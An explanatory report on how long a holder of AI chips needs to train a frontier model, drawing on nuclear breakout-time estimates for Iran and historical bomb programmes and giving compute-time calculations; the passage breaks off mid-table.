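# What besides AI chips is needed to train a frontier model, and how long it takes to acquire

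## From a stock of chips to a trained model: the stages and the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies train such models on large numbers of AI chips, which are processors that carry out very many calculations at once. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and governments that want to slow or steer AI have mostly tried to control who gets them. But a state or company that has the chips also needs a site with power, a network, software, data, methods that work and people who have done the job before. The question is how long it takes to acquire all of these.

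In August 2026 Firebird, a US company that buys chips and rents them out, opened a data centre at Hrazdan, Armenia, with 6,144 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory*. Firebird also holds a US export licence for 41,000 of the newer GB300 chips and plans to have more than 70,000 chips in the country by the end of 2027. Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project* puts the cost of the next 45,000 chips at $7–8 billion. Firebird's first named customer is Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine. Suppose the owner of a similar stock of chips had never trained a large model and decided to build a frontier model of its own.

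### The stages

The owner would start with a building, electricity and cooling. The first Hrazdan site, rated at 15 megawatts, took just over six months to deliver, with outside firms supplying the power equipment and cooling, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. A much larger, gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

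Engineers then have to link the chips into a cluster, using a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on a single calculation, and keep the cluster running when parts fail. Training software running on the cluster divides the model and its data among the chips and synchronizes their work. Another team can meanwhile collect, clean and filter the training data, which for a leading model is text and other material from across the internet.

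Developers run small experiments before the main training run. *The Smol Training Playbook*, an October 2025 guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, includes the heading "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is a small trial run in which researchers change or remove one thing to see what difference it makes. The team uses many such trials to choose a training recipe: the model's architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model as it learns), the settings and the schedule.

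The next stage is pretraining, usually the longest part of training. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, and with each error the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so Firebird's planned stock is at the lower end of that range. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers computers use in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run's compute time is its total FLOP divided by the speed the cluster sustains in practice.

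Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions by training it on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as needing a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour, and they find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from it. The team alternates between testing the model and further post-training until it is satisfied with the results.

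Some of these stages can overlap. A data team can start work before the substation's electrical transformers arrive, and researchers can run small experiments on rented chips while the data center is under construction. Other steps must happen in order. Post-training requires a pretrained base model, and a flaw in the recipe discovered halfway through pretraining may send the team back several steps. The total time is therefore shorter than the sum of the stages, and an owner who starts each task as early as possible may need little more time than the longest chain of dependent tasks takes.

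### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The length of the interval also depends on the owner's goal. The owner might aim to match the best model available when the chips were delivered, or the best one available when its own model is finished, which is a much harder target.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why smaller developers reach old levels of performance while the leaders move on to new ones. In the paper's model, spending *i* buys *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*) operations, a number that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance of *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)), which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance costs less each year (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test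 cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), which benefits the biggest spenders too.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development, suggests a higher rate, perhaps 60-fold. Meanwhile, the compute that goes into frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count.

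By a rough calculation, the two targets would be far apart within a year for a cluster that needs 90 days for a training run at today's frontier. After a year unchanged, the cluster could reach today's level in nine days at the tenfold rate (45 days at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, under two at the top). A run as large as next year's frontier run, five times today's, would take it 450 days.

There are reasons to doubt these figures. The published estimates that Epoch AI collected for pretraining range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. They rest on a small number of models whose training compute is often a guess, and they largely miss improvements in post-training. Much of the gain probably comes from better data, and some of it from methods that help only in very large runs. A newcomer with chips still has to acquire that data and those methods before it gets the tenfold reduction. Pilz and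 colleagues' main results likewise assume that actors have equal access to the improvements.

A state that wants parity with the leaders has to reach the moving frontier. For a treaty meant to keep everyone below some dangerous capability, the relevant target is the fixed level, which gets cheaper to reach every year. If the leaders stop, the frontier stops moving and the two targets are the same.

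### Why the interval matters

Chips are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily see and count. They are expensive and specialised, and a frontier run takes thousands of them. Firebird could bring its hardware into Armenia only after the US government granted a licence, and several proposals would use control over chips to regulate AI much more broadly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency to monitor how states regulate frontier AI, backed by an agreement barring states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China locate existing chips, track new ones, ban training runs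 above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

Inspectors who discover that 40,000 chips are missing can calculate how much computation the holder could do in a month, but not when it will have a frontier model, because that also depends on whether it already has a working cluster, a data set and a team. If those take two years to assemble, the other parties have time to investigate, argue and apply pressure. If they take six weeks, or if the holder prepared them legally beforehand, the other parties have little more warning than the time the training run takes.

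Advocates of an agreement already rely on guesses about this. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, to last until the next closest actor caught up, "likely in a couple of years". The second figure is in effect an estimate of how long the rest of the world would need to acquire what it lacks.

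The interval can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause, with the follower six months behind. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frontier at which the leader paused, and the leader has at most that long to respond. If it cheats two years into the pause, it needs 5.74 months, because the stock of chips has kept doubling every six months. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. The inputs are illustrative and come largely from a published scenario. The follower in the model already does its own frontier research, so a country without such a programme would also need time to create one.

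Deterrence also depends on how long it takes to get from a stock of chips to a trained model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, describes a world in which great powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This works only if they can detect and disrupt a project before a rival can turn it into a decisive advantage.

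People who write about AI agreements have borrowed two terms from nuclear policy, which has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Latency is the standing ability to build something one has not yet decided to build. A country with enrichment plants and trained physicists has nuclear latency even if it doesn't want a bomb. Breakout time is the time from deciding to build something to having it. In nuclear usage, the end point is commonly enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, and making a usable weapon from that material takes additional months or years. For AI, the natural end point is a frontier model, defined either by a fixed level of capability or by the frontier as it advances. For anyone who has to train a model from scratch, the number of chips they have sets a minimum breakout time. How much longer it actually takes depends on their latency in everything else, and a country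 can build up much of that openly by running a cloud business or a university laboratory.

### Two views of know-how

Chip owners can pay contractors to provide a building and a network, though not always quickly. People disagree more about know-how. Some think it is a lasting barrier that keeps most chip owners from the frontier for years, however much they spend. Others think published methods, hired staff and open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) have almost entirely removed that barrier.

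The case for a barrier starts from tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's formula for it, "we can know more than we can tell". Practitioners describe model training in similar terms. Hugging Face writes that published reports show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging and the sudden spikes in error during a run. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall adds that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Tunstall also mentions a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across chips, of a kind that can spoil a run for days before anyone notices. Developers also leave some things out on purpose. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025)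 observes that they often keep their post-training data and methods closed, and that even with the data a project needs engineers who can handle supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues, whose model treats compute as the main determinant of capability, concede in a footnote that access to a lot of it "does not guarantee a powerful AI model".

A chip owner need not discover all of this knowledge itself. Hugging Face complained about unwritten knowledge in the introduction to a long document that writes it down, and it had already released a free guide of nearly 100 pages on training large models efficiently. The Decoder reported that the guide took more than six months' work and a year of computing time. A chip owner can also hire people who have the knowledge that nobody can write down, or download an open-weight base model and skip pretraining. In Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, one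 researcher with a single machine reproduced the core stages of modern post-training in a matter of weeks from an open recipe. Tacit knowledge may also be getting easier to acquire. The paper that quotes Polanyi argues that language models can extract it from experts' behaviour and pass it to novices.

Neither set of evidence settles much yet. Engineers who have been through a hard training run have good reason to remember it as hard, but we can't tell from their stories how many months a competent newcomer would lose. The Pluralis result started from a base model that somebody else had trained, and it used one machine, so it didn't face the problems of training on ten thousand. Gan's calibration attributes about 81% of the follower's early progress to the leader's ideas. That fits the second view but is weak evidence for it, because the figure follows from the lag and catch-up times that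 Gan put in.

The two views lead to different predictions about newcomers. If know-how is a lasting barrier, well-funded entrants with plenty of chips should still need years, some should fail, and the quick ones should have hired people from the leading laboratories. If the barrier has nearly gone, entrants should succeed in little more than the time it takes to build a data centre and run the training computation, whoever they employ. Each view may also be right about a different target. Published methods and open weights record what worked some months ago, so they help a great deal in reaching a fixed level of capability but less in catching up with laboratories that have since improved.

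## Enriched uranium and a finished weapon: the nuclear precedent

Nuclear analysts have argued for decades, using evidence from real programmes, about how far a country with the right material is from having a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a standard weapon needs about 90%. Enrichment plants mostly use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes a little at a time. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. A state with a civilian enrichment plant therefore has part of what it needs to build a bomb, much as a state with a large data centre has part of what it needs to train a frontier model.

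A finished weapon requires many things besides enriched uranium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and a test site, and says the list is incomplete.

### What breakout time measures

Nuclear breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, but people often take it to mean the time needed to build the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says this confusion makes the danger look more immediate than it is. Most analysts follow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in using 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the benchmark for one bomb.

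Analysts calculate breakout time in much the same way as compute time. They measure enrichment in separative work units, which combine the amount of material with the degree of enrichment. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a US think tank, gives an example using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. If a plant starts with uranium already enriched to about 20%, each kilogram of 90% uranium takes 17.7 units. A plant that delivers 6,000 units a year could make 338 kilograms in that time, enough for 12 bombs, or one a month. Starting from natural uranium, each kilogram takes 170.4 units, and the same plant would need nine or ten months to make enough for one bomb. Henderson warns that these figures assume perfect performance, and that foreign sabotage has repeatedly disrupted Iran's plants. Estimates of compute time have the same weakness when they assume that a cluster never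 breaks down.

The starting material matters so much because enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to 90%. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 20%, made openly for civilian purposes, has already done most of the enrichment. A newcomer to AI who downloads an open-weight base model has a comparable head start.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers used breakout time as a target. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stockpile at 300 kilograms and the number of enriching centrifuges at 5,060 first-generation machines. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened the breakout time to about a year for the agreement's first decade. Supporters said that a year gave other governments time to respond if Iran rushed to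 build a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in May 2019. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen to three to six months.

Two years later, Albright and Burkhard (2022) estimated in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that the breakout time was zero. Iran then had 43.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains slightly more uranium-235 than the IAEA's benchmark quantity. They still thought Iran would need up to six months to make a crude weapon and a year or two to put one on a missile.

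More than four years later, Iran has no known nuclear weapon, although its stock of uranium enriched to 60% has grown about tenfold. Breakout time measures capacity, and a government can stay at the threshold for as long as it likes. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) pointed out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to build a bomb.

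### Why estimates for the remaining steps differ

Once it has the enriched uranium, a weapons programme has to convert it from gas to metal, make the components, assemble them, perhaps test the device, and fit it to a delivery system. Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, estimated that this would take Iran 6 to 18 months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank run by the former nuclear inspector David Albright, has published shorter estimates for a crude device, most fully in Albright's *Going for the Bomb*, written before the strikes of June 2025. The Israeli research institute INSS offered three scenarios in *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?* (2021), by Amos Yadlin and Ephraim Asculai.

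| Estimate | Clock starts at | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Group, 2015 | Enough material for one bomb | A warhead on a missile | 6 to 18 months |
| INSS, 2021 | Decision to build | First bomb | 4–6 months, 8–12 months or 2 years |
| Albright and Burkhard, 2022 | Decision to build, with the material almost ready | Crude weapon | Up to 6 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, 2022 | Decision to build, with the material almost ready | Weapons on missiles | 1 to 2 years |
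| Albright, before June 2025 | Decision to build | Crude weapon | 6 months or less |
| Albright, before June 2025 | Decision to build | A missile warhead and the plants to make more | About 2 years |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates use the same end point. A crude device could be exploded in an underground test or carried by truck or ship. A missile warhead takes longer to build because it has to be small and light. Crisis Group's range includes the time needed to build a missile warhead, so it is close to the Institute's longer figures.

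Another difference is how much weapon work Iran had already done. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel and some independent experts suspect that it secretly continued parts of the programme. In his estimate of six months, Albright assumes that a new effort would benefit from the earlier work.

Yadlin and Asculai show how much the total time depends on whether the tasks overlap. In their most pessimistic scenario, enrichment and weapon work take three months each and partly overlap, producing a bomb four to six months after the decision. In the middle scenario, enrichment takes five months and the weapon six, but three of those six coincide with enrichment, so the total is at least eight months. In the most optimistic, half a year of enrichment is followed by a year and a half of weapon work, for a total of two years. All three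 scenarios describe the same country at the end of 2020, and the longest is four to six times the shortest. Yadlin and Asculai favour the middle scenario, in which the weapon adds about three months to the time that enrichment takes.

Experts also disagree about how long it takes to develop a weapon. Yadlin and Asculai report that some think modern computers and dual-use technology have cut the time to several months. US intelligence agencies held that it still took at least one year and perhaps two. A country needs material for at least two devices if it wants to test one, and otherwise has to rely on an untested design, as South Africa did when it built six weapons. The Arms Control Association thinks it highly improbable that Iran would break out to build only one weapon, and each further weapon takes more material and time.

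For a government trying to stop a bomb, the time from the first visible sign matters more than the time from the decision to build it. Albright describes a crash programme in which Iran does the weapon work in secret and leaves the uranium under IAEA inspection until about two months before the end. Inspectors would probably not notice until then, and Iran might delay them some weeks more by keeping them out of a site on the pretext of a fire or an accident. The whole project might take six months, but other governments would have less than two months to react. An AI developer could shorten the warning in the same way by preparing its data, software and training recipe before diverting the chips.

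Crisis Group was less worried about an open dash, because it expected Iran to use secret plants if it ever decided to build a weapon. It also argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days of discovering a dash, so it made little practical difference whether breakout took 6, 12 or 24 months. That argument assumes that the dash would be detected promptly, that a government would be willing to strike, and that the strikes would work. The evidence on whether strikes would work is now mixed.

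### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Before the first attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb and build the weapon in about three to six months, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald from May 2026. After that attack, they raised their estimate to nine months to a year. Two months into the second war, the estimate had not changed, partly because US forces had concentrated on conventional targets.

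The 2025 strikes therefore set Iran back by roughly six months, by these estimates. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but most or all of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium probably survived. The full stock would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security places 265 to 287 kilograms of it under the site at Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the stock is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), written after a June memorandum intended to end the war, concludes that key materials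 and technologies survived and that the 2026 attacks did not fundamentally change the situation.

According to Ynet's article, Iran could turn the stock into bomb material within weeks. That would require working centrifuges, and outsiders don't know how many Iran has. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

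Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Any estimate made now has to start from assumptions about what is in the tunnels, whereas analysts in 2022 could start from a stockpile that inspectors had weighed. The figure of nine months to a year is therefore much less certain than the older ones.

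Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Albright told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. Albright accepts that knowledge can't be bombed, but says "know-how certainly can be destroyed". The intelligence estimates may not fully reflect this loss, which is much harder to measure than damage to a building.

### How quickly a weapon has followed the material

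Yadlin and Asculai write that in most, perhaps all, of the countries that built nuclear weapons, producing the fissile material was the slowest part of the project, and the rest of the weapon was ready sooner. Material production was on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks. A programme that developed the weapon while producing the material could have a device very soon after it had enough material.

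The United States opened its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943, two years before it had enough material for a bomb. American reactors had supplied enough plutonium for a test device by the early summer of 1945, and the laboratory exploded the device on 16 July. Workers finished the last uranium parts for a second type of bomb in late July, and an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Both weapons exploded within weeks of the material being ready, but thousands of people had already spent two years preparing.

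China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb nine months later, on 16 October. China spent some of that time accumulating enough material. South African scientists had a device ready in 1977 except for its uranium. Their enrichment plant began producing highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and took until late 1979 to make enough for one device, which the scientists completed at about the same time. A weapon that an aircraft could carry followed in 1982.

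Pakistan's dates are less certain. It tested a design without nuclear material in 1983. Outside estimates suggest that it had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s and could assemble one within a year or two, but it did not conduct a nuclear test until May 1998. Pakistan's leaders had political reasons to wait, and they tested about two weeks after India did, so the gap of more than a decade overstates how long the remaining steps took.

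These cases fit the lower estimates for Iran better than the higher ones, provided Iran had done the preparation. We can't infer from them how long an unprepared country would take, because all four countries started on the weapon before they had the material. All four also succeeded, and programmes that failed before producing any material had no gap to measure.

### Designing a bomb and building one

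In the 1960s the US government tested whether beginners could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, for the project, which ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that the laboratory chose them because they knew so little about the subject.

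They succeeded. A device built and tested to their plan would have had the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to interviews with the participants summarised in the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Newly declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) confirm that the project concluded a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Censors removed much of the summary report before its release, including the physicists' reading list, so outsiders can't judge how much the result depended on finding the right publications.

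In *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the young physicists' design deserved much confidence, but admits that this is a hunch and allows that more experienced people might have done better. Wellerstein's firmer objection is that the physicists built nothing, so they never had to produce material, manufacture parts or assemble a device safely. Even their experiments took place on paper. They described a test in writing, and Livermore's specialists worked out what would have happened and told them.

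In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that weapon builders need a lot of tacit knowledge, which they learn by working beside people who already have it. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that people can pass to strangers in "written documents or computer files" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if the experienced designers retired without training successors, some of the ability to make the weapons would be lost.

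MacKenzie and Spinardi take some of their evidence from the first bomb project. Its physicists, they write in The Independent, expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

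The experiment is compatible with the history of Los Alamos. Three physicists could produce a design because a design is mostly explicit knowledge. Los Alamos also had to manufacture a bomb, which took thousands of people because much of the knowledge required is tacit. How far this lesson applies to later programmes is less clear. The Los Alamos staff were solving every problem for the first time and did not know that a bomb would work. A later programme starts out knowing that it does, and has far better computers and machine tools and decades of published physics, which is why some of the experts Yadlin and Asculai describe expect weapon work to take only months.

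Two 2012 works by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, the book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* and the article "Botching the Bomb", offer evidence that the later programmes were slower. Hymans counts seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970, all of which succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average. He blames management, arguing that in states with weak institutions, leaders interfere with their scientists, set political deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, and the best people stop trying or leave.

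The management theory explains some failures well, but other things also changed from around 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, suppliers tightened export controls, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. These changes would have slowed even a well-managed project. The countries that started late may also have been poorer or less industrialised to begin with. An average over three successes is a weak basis for any forecast.

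Libya tried to avoid these problems by buying the technology. From 1997 it bought centrifuges and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and it ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. Around 2001 the network also supplied documents on weapon design. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. Much of the equipment was still in boxes. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had nobody competent to evaluate the design documents.

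So six years of purchases had produced no usable material. Libya's case only partly shows what equipment can achieve without skill, however, because the equipment was incomplete. Essential centrifuge parts had not arrived, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of components. Libya might have got further with a full delivery and more help from its suppliers, but it would have depended on them at every step. The Gulf states that now buy AI chips in bulk, by contrast, have suppliers that deliver complete systems and openly help to run them.

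### What carries over to AI

Calculations based on chips cover only one of the tasks needed to train a frontier model, just as breakout time covers only one of the tasks needed to build a nuclear weapon. The other tasks may already be finished when the clock starts. Anyone who proposes a minimum breakout time for AI has to say which event starts the clock and whether it stops when pretraining ends or when people can use the model. Nuclear estimates for one country differed several-fold when analysts left the start and end points unspecified.

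For a frontier model, however, the inputs other than chips may determine how long the work takes. Bomb programmes spent years producing the fissile material and could prepare the weapon in the meantime. A state that orders chips and builds a gigawatt data centre over two years can likewise assemble its data, training recipe and staff while it waits, so those may add little time. But a state that already has a working cluster, used for renting out computing power, is more like Iran in 2022. It already has the scarce input, so the remaining time depends on what else it has failed to prepare.

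The nuclear evidence on tacit knowledge is harder to apply to AI, because AI developers can practise legally and cheaply. A published training recipe resembles the Nth Country design in that somebody still has to carry it out. But recipes often come with working code, and a chip owner can use it to train a small model the same day, see what goes wrong and try again. The Livermore physicists had to imagine their tests, and a country that explodes a trial bomb reveals its programme to the world. A country developing AI can therefore acquire much more of the skill before anyone objects. It can also reuse its chips after a failed training run, unlike the uranium in a failed nuclear test.

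The design needed for a country's first nuclear weapon changes little from year to year. A country that copied the Hiroshima bomb would have a nuclear weapon that could destroy a city today. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about reaching a fixed level of capability, not about pursuing a moving frontier. Even fixed targets differ between the two fields, because the same AI capability takes less computation every year, while a given bomb design needs as much uranium as it ever did.

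Unlike a bomb, an AI model can help build its successor by writing training code, analysing failed runs and generating data, so a developer with one good model may get the second sooner. Newcomers can also benefit if they can rent or download a capable model, which could shorten the kind of work that depended on scarce skill in nuclear programmes. The Arms Control Association's objection that one bomb has limited security value has no real counterpart in AI, because the owner of one trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

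Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces of a violation. Crisis Group expected any trace of uranium enriched beyond civilian levels to set off an alarm. AI inspectors would lack this advantage because a chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically no different from one that has trained a permitted model. They would need records or devices that log what the chips did.

The largest difference between a nuclear weapon and a frontier model is that the model can be copied. A thief who steals a warhead has one warhead, and a buyer of blueprints still has to make everything in them, as Libya found. Model weights are a file, so someone who copies them has the finished product of the data, the training recipe, the experienced staff and the months of computation, and the original owner may not notice the theft.

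## Calculating compute time and adding the other tasks

Compute time, like the time needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, is the amount of work divided by the speed of the equipment:

*compute time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)*

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second in ideal conditions. It depends on the number format, because chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It never gets close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group calculates the figures in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

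An analyst who knows the size of the model and of its training data can work out the total for pretraining:

*total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. To predict one token, the software does two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the total. A model with a trillion active parameters and 83 trillion training tokens would need about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

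### An example with 35,000 chips

In November 2025 the US government licensed up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two Gulf firms. A GB300 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that developers have long used for training. Advertised speeds are often twice as high, because they assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At 35% utilisation, a run of that size on 35,000 chips would take:

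*5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (35,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35) ≈ 16.3 million seconds, or 189 days*

At 15% utilisation, which a newcomer might well get, the training run would take 441 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation even for established Chinese developers, whose Nvidia H800 chips have slower memory and links than the standard version.

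Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so its training run is no longer a good guide to the frontier. Leading developers seldom publish the size of their runs, but the number of chips they use gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. A training run using 200,000 of them for 90 days, in an 8-bit format and at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The 200,000 chips and 90 days are guesses, but the total is plausible for a leading model of 2026.

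| Run | Total FLOP | 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 16-bit, 15% utilisation | 8-bit, 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 days | 3.5 days | 0.8 days |
| Grok 4 (mid-2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 189 days | 441 days | 94 days |
| Plausible leading run of 2026 | 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 472 days | 1,102 days | 236 days |

The 8-bit column assumes that the chips run twice as fast in that format and that their owner knows how to train in it without degrading the model.

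For a fixed target such as DeepSeek-R1, almost all of the owner's time would go into the other tasks. A model that small couldn't use all 35,000 chips efficiently, but a tenth of them would finish the run in about two weeks. An owner trying to reach the frontier would need most of a year for the run alone, while competing with companies that have far more chips. The 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

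The size of the run is often the least certain number in the calculation. When a developer reports hardware or model details, Epoch AI expects its estimate of the run's size to be within a factor of three. When its analysts have to guess both the hardware and the training time, they allow for being off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. By comparison, raising utilisation from 15% to 50% shortens the calculated time by a factor of slightly more than three.

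A very long run may also not be worth starting. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. An owner with a fixed stock of chips gains only from better methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, an owner facing a 441-day run could wait six months, train in 140 days and finish about four months sooner. If they improve only twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, waiting would delay the finish. Waiting also makes no sense for an owner cut off from other people's research, which could happen to a country that had broken an agreement.

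### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the duration of one successful pretraining run. Developers use most of their research compute for other things, including experiments, generating artificial training data, and models they never release. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that developers need experiments because they want to be sure their methods are right before paying for a long run.

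Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models for its users and about $5 billion on research and training. The second figure depends on an accounting assumption, because the documents spread the cost of research compute over an unspecified number of years. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced. The largest run was for GPT-4.5 and probably took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the spending on research and training.

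Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' published models:

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
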